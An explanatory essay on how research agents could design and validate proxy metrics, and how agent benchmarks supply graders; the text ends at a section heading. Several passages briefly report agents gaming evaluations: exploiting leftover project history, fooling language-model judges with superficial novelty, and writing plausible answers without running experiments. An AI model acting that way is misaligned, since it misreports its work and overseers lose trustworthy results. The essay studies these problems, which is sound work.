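# Whether AI research agents can build their own evaluation metrics

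## What does a researcher do when there is no trusted metric?

A research agent is a language model that runs experiments over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a shell (a program for running typed commands). It works inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and a memory and runs it in a loop, where it acts, reads the result and acts again. AI developers now use research agents to write training code for other models, run it, and look for changes that improve the result. People test how well agents do this with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a way of scoring each one.

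Scoring an agent's work usually requires a metric and a grader. A metric is a rule that turns the result of some work into a number, such as the share of photographs that a program labels correctly. A grader is a program, supplied with the task, that applies the metric to the agent's work. With a grader, a researcher can try changes and keep the ones that raise the number.

Much research has no trusted metric. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) covers tasks with and without one. Body tracking and two other tasks had labelled answers, and an agent passed if its score came close to a scientist's. For statistical comparisons and two other kinds of task, labels did not exist or were impractical to obtain, so the grading compared the agent's output with a scientist's own solution, which required a scientist to have already done the task.

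A researcher without a trusted metric has to build one. It will usually be a proxy metric, which stands in for an outcome that is slow, expensive or impossible to observe. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) represents the outcome as a function q that nobody can compute and the proxy as a computable function e, and calls the distance between them the proxy-quality gap. The harder a system searches for high values of e, the more likely it is that e overstates q for the highest-scoring result it finds.

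Building and using such a measure comes down to six decisions:

1. Say which outcome matters.
2. Choose a proxy for it.
3. Collect data and split it.
4. Check the measure on cases with a known answer.
5. Decide how large a difference to believe.
6. Revise the measure when it misleads.

In practice, these steps don't stay in order, since a failed check often sends the researcher back to choosing a proxy or defining the outcome. For example, suppose a team runs a news app that uses a language model to condense each article to five sentences. Readers complain that the summaries contain claims that aren't in the articles. The team wants a model that makes fewer unsupported statements, but no score for this exists.

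### Which outcome matters

The readers' complaint covers two different faults. A statement can be unsupported by the article, or it can be false. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a statement that is unsupported but true. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for the London mayoral race, without naming the year of the election. One model's summary added "2016", which was the correct year.

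Over 90% of the material that the summarisers of 2020 added from outside the article was wrong, so the two faults mostly coincided. But the summariser with the most useful general pretraining also had the highest share of true additions, so the two targets probably differ more for today's much more knowledgeable models. The team chooses to measure unsupported statements rather than false ones, because readers treat the summary as an account of the article. It decides to count the share of summaries with at least one unsupported statement. It also notes that summaries must not get worse at telling the reader the main point.

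### Two tempting proxies

People could measure this fairly well by checking every summary against its article, but repeating that after each change to the model would cost too much. So the team looks for an automatic metric.

The obvious candidate is word overlap with a reference summary written by a person for the same article, but this can score a false summary above an accurate one. The standard measures of this kind are called ROUGE. A common variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the score is 2L/(m + n). If the reference is "The council approved the new bridge on Tuesday", the false summary "The council rejected the new bridge on Tuesday" shares seven of its eight words and scores 0.88. The accurate summary "Councillors voted on Tuesday to build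 a new crossing" shares two words in order and scores 0.24.

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) points out that overlap metrics such as ROUGE can miss a minor change that reverses a fact, because the rest of the text still matches. For *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), reviewers read 200 articles alongside model-written summaries and found factual inconsistencies in 60 of the summaries. The field's usual evaluation protocol at the time relied on ROUGE and did not check factual consistency.

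Maynez and colleagues measured this mismatch. Three annotators marked unsupported passages in summaries of 500 BBC articles, and ROUGE scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.20 with their verdicts. The references were part of the problem. Of the human-written ones, 76.9% contained material that the article did not support, because journalists had written them as opening sentences and included what they already knew. A model that imitates such references learns to add unsupported material. ROUGE did give its highest score to the summariser that was also the most faithful of the four in the human study. It ranked the other three in exactly the reverse order of faithfulness, though the ROUGE differences among those three were not statistically significant. A team could put more work into writing cleaner references, but it would still have the bridge problem.

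The other candidate is the summarising model's own confidence, which is easy to get from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or by asking it. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge ought to be less sure, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) cites studies in which models made fewer errors when they declined to answer at low certainty. In the paper's own experiments, however, models also produced fabrications with high certainty.

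Asking the model how confident it is looks worse. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), four families of models stated their confidence in their answers. The chance that a randomly drawn correct answer got a higher confidence than a randomly drawn fabrication (the AUC) ranged from 0.28 to 0.36, where 0.5 is guessing, so the models tended to be more confident in their fabrications. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study on guessing an author's age, stated confidence was either unrelated or inversely related to correctness for five of six frontier models. None of this work concerned summarising. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion, that measures of uncertainty catch some classes of fabrication but no single one is reliable across tasks.

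A more basic problem for the news team is that confidence, at best, tracks whether a statement is true, while the team has decided to measure whether the article supports it. A model whose confidence matched its accuracy perfectly would still be sure that the election took place in 2016, whether or not the article gave the year.

The team settles on a judge, a second language model that reads the article and one sentence of the summary and answers whether the article supports the sentence. In the BBC study, the score of a program trained to recognise when one text follows from another correlated at 0.43 with the human verdicts, more than twice as high as ROUGE. That is some evidence for this family of measures and a reason to try a judge, but it is little evidence that this judge works on these articles.

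### Data, and a check on the judge

The team collects 6,000 articles and trains the summarising model on 4,000 of them. Another 1,000 form the validation split, which the team keeps out of training and uses to compare versions of the model during development. The last 1,000 are the hidden test, which the team uses only at the end to compute the final score. (The BBC dataset has the same three parts, with about 204,000 articles for training and 11,000 for each of the others.) When an agent does the work, the hidden test consists of data or checks that the agent never sees.

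Splitting the data at random is not quite enough, because two newspapers often carry the same agency story. If one copy lands in the training data and the other in the hidden test, the model gets credit for remembering. This is leakage, in which information from the validation or test data reaches the model during training and inflates its score. Leakage can also happen outside the team's control. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) warns that human-written reference summaries may leak into the training data of language models. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to building such tests from the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar problem, in which the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the project history left by earlier attempts.

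Before trusting the judge, the team labels 400 sentences by hand and plants some errors, such as swapped names and dates. The check needs care because small error rates compound across the sentences of a summary. A judge that wrongly flags one supported sentence in ten would flag 41% of flawless five-sentence summaries (1 − 0.9⁵, if its mistakes are independent). An error rate near one in ten is realistic. *Averaging Bias* (2026) checked model judges on 492 summary sentences, and the best judge disagreed with the human annotator on 10 to 14% of them, depending on the benchmark.

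The wording of the instruction can matter more than the choice of judge. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with people at labelling answers to general-knowledge questions as factually correct or not. When instructed to flag anything that went beyond a short reference answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of 300 answers from one model and missed no real errors. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.02, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An instruction that distinguished information missing from the reference answer from information that contradicted it raised this to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.69 under the first instruction, so a judge's strength does not predict how it will interpret an ambiguous instruction. Two people labelling independently reached 0.81, and ROUGE-L scored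 between 0.35 and 0.47.

The news team faces the opposite risk, that its judge might pass true additions it ought to flag. So the team rewrites the instruction until the judge catches the planted "2016"s and raises a false alarm on only one sentence in fifty. Even at that rate, the judge wrongly flags about 10% of clean summaries. The team tunes the wording on half of its labelled sentences and keeps the other half for a final check. The human labels may also be wrong. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) cites work in which fresh human annotation substantially changed the outcome of an evaluation.

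### How much to believe, and when to start over

The team trains a new version. On 200 validation articles, the judge finds an unsupported statement in 30% of the old model's summaries and 24% of the new model's. The standard error of the difference is √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.24 × 0.76/200), or about 4.4 percentage points, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points worse to 15 points better. With all 1,000 validation articles and the same rates, the range narrows to between 2 and 10 points better, and the team can start to believe the new model is better. Large effects can be detected with far fewer examples. Anthropic's engineers suggest that 20 to 50 tasks are enough early in a project, when each change to a system tends to have an obvious impact.

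Luck also enters through training, because the same recipe with a different random seed gives a somewhat different model. As Akhbari notes, researchers cannot distinguish a gain from noise with a single seed. Picking the best of many versions adds more luck. If the team trains twenty versions of exactly equal quality and the errors in measuring them are independent, the best of the twenty will look about 2.5 points better than it is, even on 1,000 articles. The team uses the hidden test to catch this error, which is why they may use it only once.

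Later, the score improves while the summaries get worse. A new version brings the rate of flagged summaries down to the judge's own false-alarm rate, but when somebody on the team reads fifty of them, they find that the model now copies the opening of the article. Every sentence is supported, but the summaries are useless. Maynez and colleagues anticipated this problem. A document always supports its own first sentence, so they advise pairing a measure of support with one that compares the summary to a reference. ROUGE is a poor measure of support, but it can serve as this check on content. The two measures can conflict. When Maynez and colleagues used support scores to pick the best of four candidate summaries for each article, the share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% to 31.5%, while ROUGE-L fell from 31.3 to 28.9.

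A measure can also mislead by being too harsh. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents, partly because the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. However, a team that keeps revising a measure until its favourite model wins learns nothing from the result. The news team therefore uses its hand-labelled cases to settle the new rule before looking at which version benefits, then rescores all the old versions.

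### The same project with a grader attached

Suppose the team is instead given a finished program that takes 1,000 summaries and returns a score, and is told to raise that score. Somebody else has already settled which kind of unsupported statement matters, what can be measured in its place, and whether the judge agrees with people. If the program's test articles stay hidden, the team still has to hold back data of its own and decide which differences are real. The rest of the work is raising the score by finding better training examples, trying other training methods and fixing code. That can be very hard, but it is a different job from designing the metric.

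Tests of research agents commonly have this second form. In *ResearchGym* (2026), each task takes its metric from a published paper, and a grader computes the score from the files the agent leaves behind. *Into the Unknown* (2026) argues more generally that benchmarks grade agents against a reference point that exists because a human has already done the work. Systems that use agents to improve AI work the same way. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed several and found that humans had decided what to test, how to score it and how to keep repeated measurement affordable. When Anthropic had Claude train models to behave more safely, the company called measuring success in alignment research "enormously challenging" and had Claude try to improve scores on existing public benchmarks.

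If a test supplies the grader, can we still learn enough from its scores about an agent's ability to measure its own success? And how could anyone test that ability directly, when marking the test seems to require the metric that the researcher lacks?

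## Which parts of this job do benchmarks with a supplied grader leave out?

Benchmarks with a supplied grader most consistently leave out the choice of what to measure. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench* from 75 machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle. They picked competitions with clear problem statements, clean data and clear metrics, and they acknowledge that in real AI research "figuring out the dataset and metrics is part of the problem". Many benchmarks also handle later steps, such as holding back data or deciding which version of a model is best, but they differ in how many.

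Seven benchmarks cover most of the range. In MLE-bench, an agent gets a competition's description and data and has up to 24 hours to submit a file of predictions. AIRS-Bench (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar format for 20 tasks from published machine learning papers. Four of the other five benchmarks start the agent from existing code. FML-bench (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a working method to improve for each of eight basic problems, such as fairness and privacy. AI4AI-Bench (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has agents rewrite the training algorithms in ten research projects. ResearchGym uses the code of five conference papers with the papers' own methods removed, and the agent tries to beat the remaining baselines. EXP-Bench (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a question from a published paper and has it design, run and interpret an experiment.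 In MLR-Bench, the most open of the seven, agents write papers on topics from research workshops, and a language model grades the papers.

| Benchmark | Goal | Metric | Validation split | Score feedback during the work | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Competition | Competition | Agent | None; a tool checks only the file format | Grader with hidden test labels, then comparison with human competitors |
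| AIRS-Bench | Designers | Designers, from a published paper | Agent | Agent sees the evaluation code but not the test labels | Grader with hidden test labels |
| AI4AI-Bench | Designers | Designers | Designers supply a fast proxy | Proxy score, without limit, for four hours | Hidden metric, after a fresh training run |
| ResearchGym | Source paper | Source paper | Not needed for feedback | Agent can call the grader | The same grader |
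| FML-bench | Designers | Designers | Not needed for feedback | Agent runs the supplied evaluation | Best test result of any version |
| EXP-Bench | Source paper | Mostly the source paper | Part of the experiment to be reproduced | No score | Language model compares the work with the paper's; a program checks that the code runs |
| MLR-Bench | Workshop topic | Agent | Agent | No score | Language model reads the paper |

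### The metric

In five of the seven benchmarks, the agent optimizes a metric that someone else chose. The same is true of benchmarks for post-training, the further training that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. In PostTrainBench (Lupidi et al.), agents train four language models to score as high as possible on five existing benchmarks. RSIBench-Data (Chi et al.) fixes the training software, so agents make decisions only about data. Outside benchmarks, the user also writes the scoring function for AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind in which language models propose changes to a program and the system keeps those that score well.

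When a task supplies the metric, an agent cannot act on any doubts about it. One AIRS-Bench task has agents answer open-ended questions and scores the answers with ROUGE-1, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 therefore has the same weakness as the overlap metric that gave a false summary about the bridge the higher score. A researcher who chose ROUGE-1 for a new project would have to defend that choice, but the agent's job is to raise its score.

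A supplied metric can also go wrong in the scoring. In FML-bench's privacy task, the agent defends an image classifier against an attacker who tries to work out which pictures were in its training data. The stated aim is to lower the attacker's AUC towards 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing. However, the results treat lower as better even below 0.5, so an agent that stopped at 0.5 as instructed would have ranked below the winning entry, which has 0.175. An attacker could reverse all its answers against that entry and reach 0.825, which is higher than the 0.811 against the baseline. If the reported figures are the AUC that the task describes, the winning defence protects privacy slightly worse than the baseline does.

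In EXP-Bench, the agent designs an experiment, but it probably often knows the metric from the start. It receives a description of the method, and the setup that Kon and colleagues extracted to write the tasks includes evaluation metrics. A language model grades the design by the share of criteria it meets in a reference design, which Kon and colleagues extracted from the published paper. The reference design specifies "key variables, constants, and procedures", which may include the metric in some tasks. They classified incomplete metric code, which had a prevalence of 2.15%, as a failure of implementation rather than design. Where a task does grade the choice of metric, the agent earns the mark by agreeing with the published paper, so it would lose the mark if it chose a better metric.

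Of the seven benchmarks, only MLR-Bench clearly leaves the choice of metric to the agent. That choice affects the grade only to the extent that the language model reading the paper notices whether the metric was a good one. EvalResearchBench comes closer to testing the missing skill because its agents have to build the evaluators themselves.

### The split and the feedback

Benchmarks differ more in the data they supply. In MLE-bench, the agent gets labelled training examples and unlabelled test examples. It can send its predictions to a checking tool any number of times, but the tool only confirms that the file is valid. To compare two versions of its model, the agent therefore has to hold back some of the training examples itself. Human competitors on Kaggle, by contrast, could often submit up to five times a day and see a score on a public leaderboard.

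This is real practice in building a validation split, though mostly an easy kind. Chan and colleagues kept only competitions whose training and test data came from the same distribution, so a random split usually works. Some competitions need more care. For one about lung disease, they built the hidden test by setting aside whole patients. If an agent split that data at random, one patient's records could land on both sides, and the agent's validation score would be too high. For a competition about predicting purchases from the clothing retailer H&M, the hidden test is the last seven days of the data, so a matching validation split would also be by date.

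Agents in AIRS-Bench also get training data and unlabelled test data, and at least one handled the split well. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, an agent running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used five-fold cross-validation. It divided the training data into five parts, trained on four, predicted the fifth, and repeated this until every example had a prediction from a model that had not trained on it. The agent did this with two language models and used the held-out predictions to learn how to combine them. It reached 93.1% accuracy, against 90.5% for the best published result that Lupidi and colleagues had found.

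AI4AI-Bench instead gives the agent a proxy metric that takes little compute, which it may query without limit during its four hours. Chi and colleagues then take the agent's code, train a model from scratch for up to 12 hours, and apply a final metric that the agent could not compute. The agent still has to judge whether a change that helps in a short test will also help in a long run, but it doesn't have to invent the proxy. On some tasks the proxy uses data from the same corpus as the final evaluation, since the full evaluation would not fit into four hours. Chi and colleagues also score the three most recent saved copies of each model and count the best, so the agent does not have to choose among them.

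In ResearchGym, the agent gets the baseline scores at the start and can run a script to grade any sub-task while it works. The same grader produces the benchmark's reported results, so an agent can do well without setting aside test data of its own.

FML-bench goes furthest in removing the choice of a final version. The agent receives training and evaluation commands, along with evaluation files it cannot edit. Zou and colleagues report the best test result from any of its versions over three rounds of up to 100 steps. The selection gap is the hidden-test result of an agent's best version minus that of the version it chose by its own validation. In FML-bench this gap is zero by construction because the agent never chooses a final version.

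Counting the best test result also favours agents that make more attempts, for the same reason that the best of the news team's twenty equal versions looked better than it was. The best of 100 equal versions will look about 2.5 standard errors too good, and the best of seven about 1.4. In the experiments, a system called The AI Scientist, which tries many ideas in parallel, completed all its steps, while Claude Code stopped early and completed 7% on average. Many of the improvements look too large to be luck (one went from 0.27 to 0.78), but the difference in attempts makes small differences between agents hard to interpret. It also complicates the paper's finding that broader exploration goes with better results, since agents that explore more widely may score better only because they make more attempts.

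### Does a hidden score capture the skill anyway?

Someone could object that these omissions matter less than they seem to, because a hidden final score already rewards good measurement. An agent with a leaky validation split will submit a model that only looked good in validation, and its final score will be lower as a result. On this view, an agent that does well across 75 competitions must be measuring its own work properly, so a separate test is unnecessary.

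The objection is partly right, because an agent that selects poorly among its own attempts does lose points. Chan and colleagues saw this when they ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in a harness called AIDE for 100 hours per competition. Each hour they saved the attempt that AIDE had picked as best, and they graded the saved attempts afterwards. The number of medals sometimes went down as the agent kept working, because AIDE searches through many candidate solutions and had an imperfect way of picking the best one. An agent that keeps scoring near the top in competitions where small differences decide the ranking therefore probably has decent validation.

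The problem is working backwards from a score to its cause. Suppose an agent produces several versions of a model. Call the hidden-test result of the best one B and the selection gap G. The final score is then

S = B − G.

An agent with B = 0.90 and G = 0.05 scores 0.85, and so does an agent with B = 0.85 and G = 0. The first builds better models but picks badly among them, while the second builds weaker models and picks the best one. They need different fixes, but to tell them apart, someone has to run every version through the hidden test, including those the agents discarded.

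Even that doesn't separate the two abilities completely, because measurement also affects B. Agents use their validation results to decide what to try next, so if those results are noisy, an agent may drop a good idea after one unlucky run and never build the version that would have scored 0.90. Its selection gap could still be zero, and the loss would look like poor modelling. A high score doesn't prove that the agent measured carefully either, because when one version is far better than the rest, even a careless split is enough to identify it.

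AI4AI-Bench shows that a low score can have several explanations. Chi and colleagues use a scale on which 0.1 is the algorithm the agent was given and 1.0 is the best possible result. Of 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, lower than the algorithm they started with. One explanation is poor measurement, where agents trusted a gain on the proxy that disappeared in the 12-hour run. But an attempt also scores zero if the code fails to produce a model. And 27 of the 290 submissions changed nothing, so for those a score slightly below 0.1 could be random variation between runs of the same code. We can't tell from the final scores alone how many of the 124 low scores each explanation accounts for.

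Agents in ResearchGym had much less need to measure anything themselves, because the grader was available throughout. An agent based on GPT-5 still improved on the baselines in only 1 of 15 runs. ResearchGym attributes such failures to impatience, poor use of time and overconfidence in weak ideas, among other things. Overconfidence is arguably a fault of judgement about evidence, but the result shows that agents can score badly even when the benchmark does nearly all the measuring for them. A low score in a benchmark with less feedback is therefore weak evidence of poor validation.

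The harness is another confounder. In tests by Chan and colleagues, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with the AIDE harness, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. AIDE keeps prompting the model to improve its work until time runs out, while the other two often finished early, sometimes within minutes. AIDE's code also selects the final attempt, so the medal rate partly measures that selection rule. Many runs failed before selection could matter. Only 54.9% of GPT-4o's attempts with AIDE ended in a valid submission, compared with 82.8% for OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model tested.

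The hidden test can also be noisy. In an MLE-bench competition on finding structures in images of kidney tissue, the test has three samples, so an agent could choose the better of two versions for good reasons and still get the lower score.

These problems concern the parts of the job that a benchmark leaves to the agent. The objection fails completely for the choice of metric, because the agent doesn't make that choice and the score can't reflect it. Suppose one agent would have given the news team ROUGE, and another would have built a judge and checked it against human labels. If both were told to maximise the same metric, they could easily get the same score.

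### Why designers supply the grader

One good reason for these choices is objectivity. The ResearchGym paper argues that agents can game language-model judges with superficial novelty, and that the judges' scores correlate poorly with the results of running the experiment. Kon and colleagues found a similar problem when they used a judge: agents running in OpenHands often wrote plausible answers without running the experiment, and still earned partial marks for design and implementation. They responded by also requiring several parts to be correct at once. On the tasks where they ran the agents' code, the average score was 20.6% after a check for forbidden shortcuts. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion both had to be right, and to 0.2% when the implementation also had to be right and the code had to run.

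A second reason for supplying the grader is to keep scores comparable. MLE-bench awards medals by placing an agent on the leaderboard of the original human competition, and ResearchGym divides an agent's score by that of the paper's own method. Neither comparison would mean anything if the agent were scored with its own metric.

Once the metrics are fixed, designers still have to combine them, and a careless choice of scale can mislead. One of Chi and colleagues' tasks uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts real text, where 1 is perfect. A submission lowered it from 53.4 to 16.2, which closes 71% of the distance to a perfect score on the raw scale. But perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, and that error fell from 3.98 to 2.79, which closes only 30% of the distance. Chi and colleagues use the second figure because it is on the same kind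 of scale as their other prediction tasks. Agents in the benchmark never have to do this kind of reasoning about metrics.

A supplied grader also makes it practical to score many runs. Lupidi and colleagues ran 14 agents on 20 tasks at least 10 times each, and experts could not realistically have read the results of all 2,800 or more runs. Building a grader takes a lot of work, and the ResearchGym paper calls reliable grading the main bottleneck in adding new tasks, but once the grader exists it can score any number of runs. Chi and colleagues add that a benchmark like theirs could be used to train agents by reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward, so they want a score that distinguishes between failures instead of a simple pass or fail. Agents trained this way would get a lot of practice at improving a given metric but little at choosing one.

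The need for a grader also determines which research gets into a benchmark. The ResearchGym team started with 1,387 papers, cut them to 90 with automatic filters, and chose five by hand, partly based on whether the results allowed objectively verifiable grading. Chan and colleagues excluded competitions whose grading they could not replicate, and Chi and colleagues required a metric that they could recompute within half a day on one GPU. These rules are sensible for building a benchmark, but together they select problems that already have a trusted metric, where researchers have the least need to build one.

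## How can one tell whether a proxy metric is good?

A proxy metric should be valid, reliable, and sensitive. It is valid if it measures the intended thing, reliable if it gives the same result when repeated with nothing changed, and sensitive if it separates versions that truly differ.

The news team's judge could fail in any of these ways. It is invalid to the extent that it passes unsupported additions like "2016". It is unreliable if it passes a sentence on one run and flags the same sentence on the next. It is insensitive if almost every summary already passes, because a better model then has little room to score higher.

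### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas from the social sciences into machine learning, and they start with a person's height. If the true height is h, the nth measurement gives

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where εₙ is the error. With a ruler the errors fall on both sides of the truth, so the average of many measurements approaches h. Now suppose the heights come from dating profiles. People overstate their height there, men more than women, and averaging a thousand profiles leaves that error in place. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) puts the distinction in general terms: random errors concern reliability and systematic errors concern validity.

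An unreliable measure often gives very different scores to something that has barely changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience, whose school district rated him with a model based on changes in students' test scores. He got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers rarely change that much in a year, so at least one of the scores was probably badly wrong.

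An invalid measure can still be reliable, so consistent results don't show that a measure is valid. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) had four models try to fix 50 software bugs, five times each. It compared the submit rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent hands in a patch, with the resolve rate, which is the share in which the patch passes the project's tests.

| Model | Submit rate | Resolve rate |
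|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% |

The submit rate was very stable. When Mehta resampled the results, GPT-5 ranked first by submit rate in 98% of the resamples and Gemini ranked last in all of them. But Gemini fixed more bugs than GPT-5, so more data would only have made a team more confident in the wrong ranking. On 19 of the 50 bugs, GPT-5 submitted a patch every time and none of the patches worked.

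Mehta concedes that nobody running a careful benchmark would use the submit rate, but replies that people who monitor agents in everyday use rarely have a trustworthy test for each fix, so they watch signals like this one. Any researcher without a trusted metric is in the same position.

Sensitivity gets less attention. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, readers have little way of knowing whether a gap between two models is larger than the noise. Sensitivity also depends on the comparison. A test that easily distinguishes a small model from one a hundred times larger may not distinguish two versions of the same model, which is what a research agent usually needs to do.

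### Checking validity without a right answer

The simplest way to check a measure is to correlate it with a trusted one, which psychologists call a criterion. For example, an employer can check whether a test with wooden blocks predicts job performance by testing applicants and later correlating their scores with their performance. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked what to do when researchers accept no criterion as fully adequate. Many tests were supposed to measure traits such as anxiety, for which the best available criterion was a psychiatrist's rating, and that rating might be no more accurate than the test.

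Cronbach and Meehl's answer was construct validity. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that people are supposed to have and that a test is supposed to reflect. Nobody can observe it, but a theory of it predicts a pattern of results that researchers can check. In Cronbach and Meehl's invented example, a test called X correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. X might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, it should also correlate with other students' ratings of tenseness (0.45 in the example) and with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shocks (0.55). If it measures ambition, it should correlate with social class and career aims, and in the example it hardly does. The lack of those correlations supports the anxiety interpretation as much as the other correlations do.

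The news team can do the same with its judge, without any human labels. If the judge measures support, its score for a summary should fall when the team deletes the passage of the article that the summary relies on. The score should be close to the minimum when the team pairs a summary with an unrelated article, and it should not change when the team changes only the formatting or replaces a word with a longer synonym.

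A proxy can end up more trustworthy than the criterion that first justified it. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, people first trusted the thermometer because its mercury rose when things felt hotter. They then found that different observers agreed on the readings and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. The sense of touch, which had been the criterion, became less important. Similarly, when a team's judge disagrees with its human labels, the judge may be right. But trust in the thermometer rested on outside evidence, such as melting points, and the team would need similar evidence before trusting its judge over the labels.

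Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, and three of them matter most for proxy metrics. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, discriminant validity if it does not also track something else, and predictive validity if it predicts related facts that were not used to construct it.

Agreement with other measures is the easiest of these to get and to overrate. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts new arrests as new crimes. Jacobs and Wallach note that its scores would probably correlate with those of other programs that rely on arrests, because they would all count false arrests and miss crimes that lead to no arrest. Similarly, the news team would learn little from a second judge that uses the same language model and instructions.

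Discriminant validity is especially hard to establish for language models, because larger models do better at nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) applied the standard statistical method from psychology to a large set of public leaderboard results and found that the dominant factor behind the scores appeared to be a proxy for model size. So two benchmarks can correlate strongly across a wide range of models without measuring the same ability. A stricter check of a proxy metric would compare models of similar size, or versions of one model.

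In Bean and colleagues' review, 53.4% of the benchmark papers presented evidence of construct validity. That count is generous, since it includes papers that merely suggested their design better captured what users want. The review's percentages are also approximate, because agreement on the 46 papers that two reviewers coded separately averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These checks cannot settle some disagreements about a metric. For example, whether a true but unsupported "2016" counts as a fault depends on what the team cares about. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for separating debates about concepts from debates about instruments, partly so that people who are not engineers can join the debates about concepts.

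### Matching the order or matching the level

Sometimes a researcher does have trusted scores for a few models, perhaps from an expensive evaluation, and wants a cheap evaluator that can replace that evaluation. An evaluator can rank the models correctly without giving them the right scores. Zhang and colleagues measure ranking and scoring separately in EvalResearchBench, using the following two formulas.

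Pairwise agreement measures order. Take every pair of models whose reference scores differ, and call the number of such pairs P. Let C be the number that the evaluator puts in the same order as the reference and T the number that it ties. Then

pairwise agreement = (C + T/2) / P.

Score measures level as well as order. It is 100 times the concordance correlation coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin published in 1989. If x stands for the evaluator's scores, y for the reference scores, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages,

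Score = 100 × 2 Cov(x, y) / [Var(x) + Var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²].

The covariance in the numerator is large when x and y rise and fall together. The last term in the denominator grows when the evaluator is too generous or too harsh on average, and the two variances lower the result when the evaluator's scores are too spread out or not spread out enough. Only an exact match gives 100. If an evaluator gives every model the same number, the covariance is zero, so its Score is 0. It also ties every pair, so its pairwise agreement is 50%.

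Suppose four models have these scores:

| Model | Reference | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The reference has an average of 0.65 and a variance of 0.0125. Evaluator 1 gives exactly half of each reference score. All six pairs are in the right order, so its pairwise agreement is 100%. Its average is 0.325, its variance is 0.003125 and its covariance with the reference is 0.00625, so

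Score = 100 × 0.0125 / (0.003125 + 0.0125 + 0.105625) ≈ 10.

Most of the damage comes from the last term, the squared difference between 0.325 and 0.65.

Evaluator 2 puts D above C, so it has five of six pairs right, or 83%. Its average is 0.65, the same as the reference, its variance is 0.0117 and its covariance is 0.0095, so

Score = 100 × 0.019 / (0.0117 + 0.0125 + 0) ≈ 79.

Evaluator 1 is better for choosing a model because it ranks every pair correctly. Both evaluators rank A first of the four, but an agent that improves a model step by step makes many smaller comparisons. If the agent had version C and tried version D, Evaluator 2 would rank D higher, and the agent would switch to the worse model.

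Evaluator 2 is better for reporting progress. It scores the best model at 0.78, close to its true score of 0.80. Evaluator 1 scores the same model at 0.40, which would lead a reader to conclude that the model fails most of the time.

Evaluator 1's fault is also easier to repair, because anyone with reference scores for a few models can see that doubling its scores corrects them. No rescaling that preserves the order of Evaluator 2's scores can move C above D. But Evaluator 1's gaps between models are half as wide, a weakness that neither formula shows. If each score is the share of 200 independent questions that a model passes, the reference gap between A and B is about 2.3 standard errors, while Evaluator 1's gap is about one. Evaluator 1 would need roughly five times as many questions to separate A from B equally well. Doubling its scores doesn't help, because that doubles the noise too.

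Pairwise agreement is also coarse when there are few models. With four models, one reversal lowers it by 17 points, whether the two models are nearly equal or far apart. But it still reveals bad proxies. The submit rate puts only two of the six pairs of Mehta's models in the same order as the resolve rate. This 33% agreement is worse than the result of giving every model the same score.

### Checking a proxy against later outcomes

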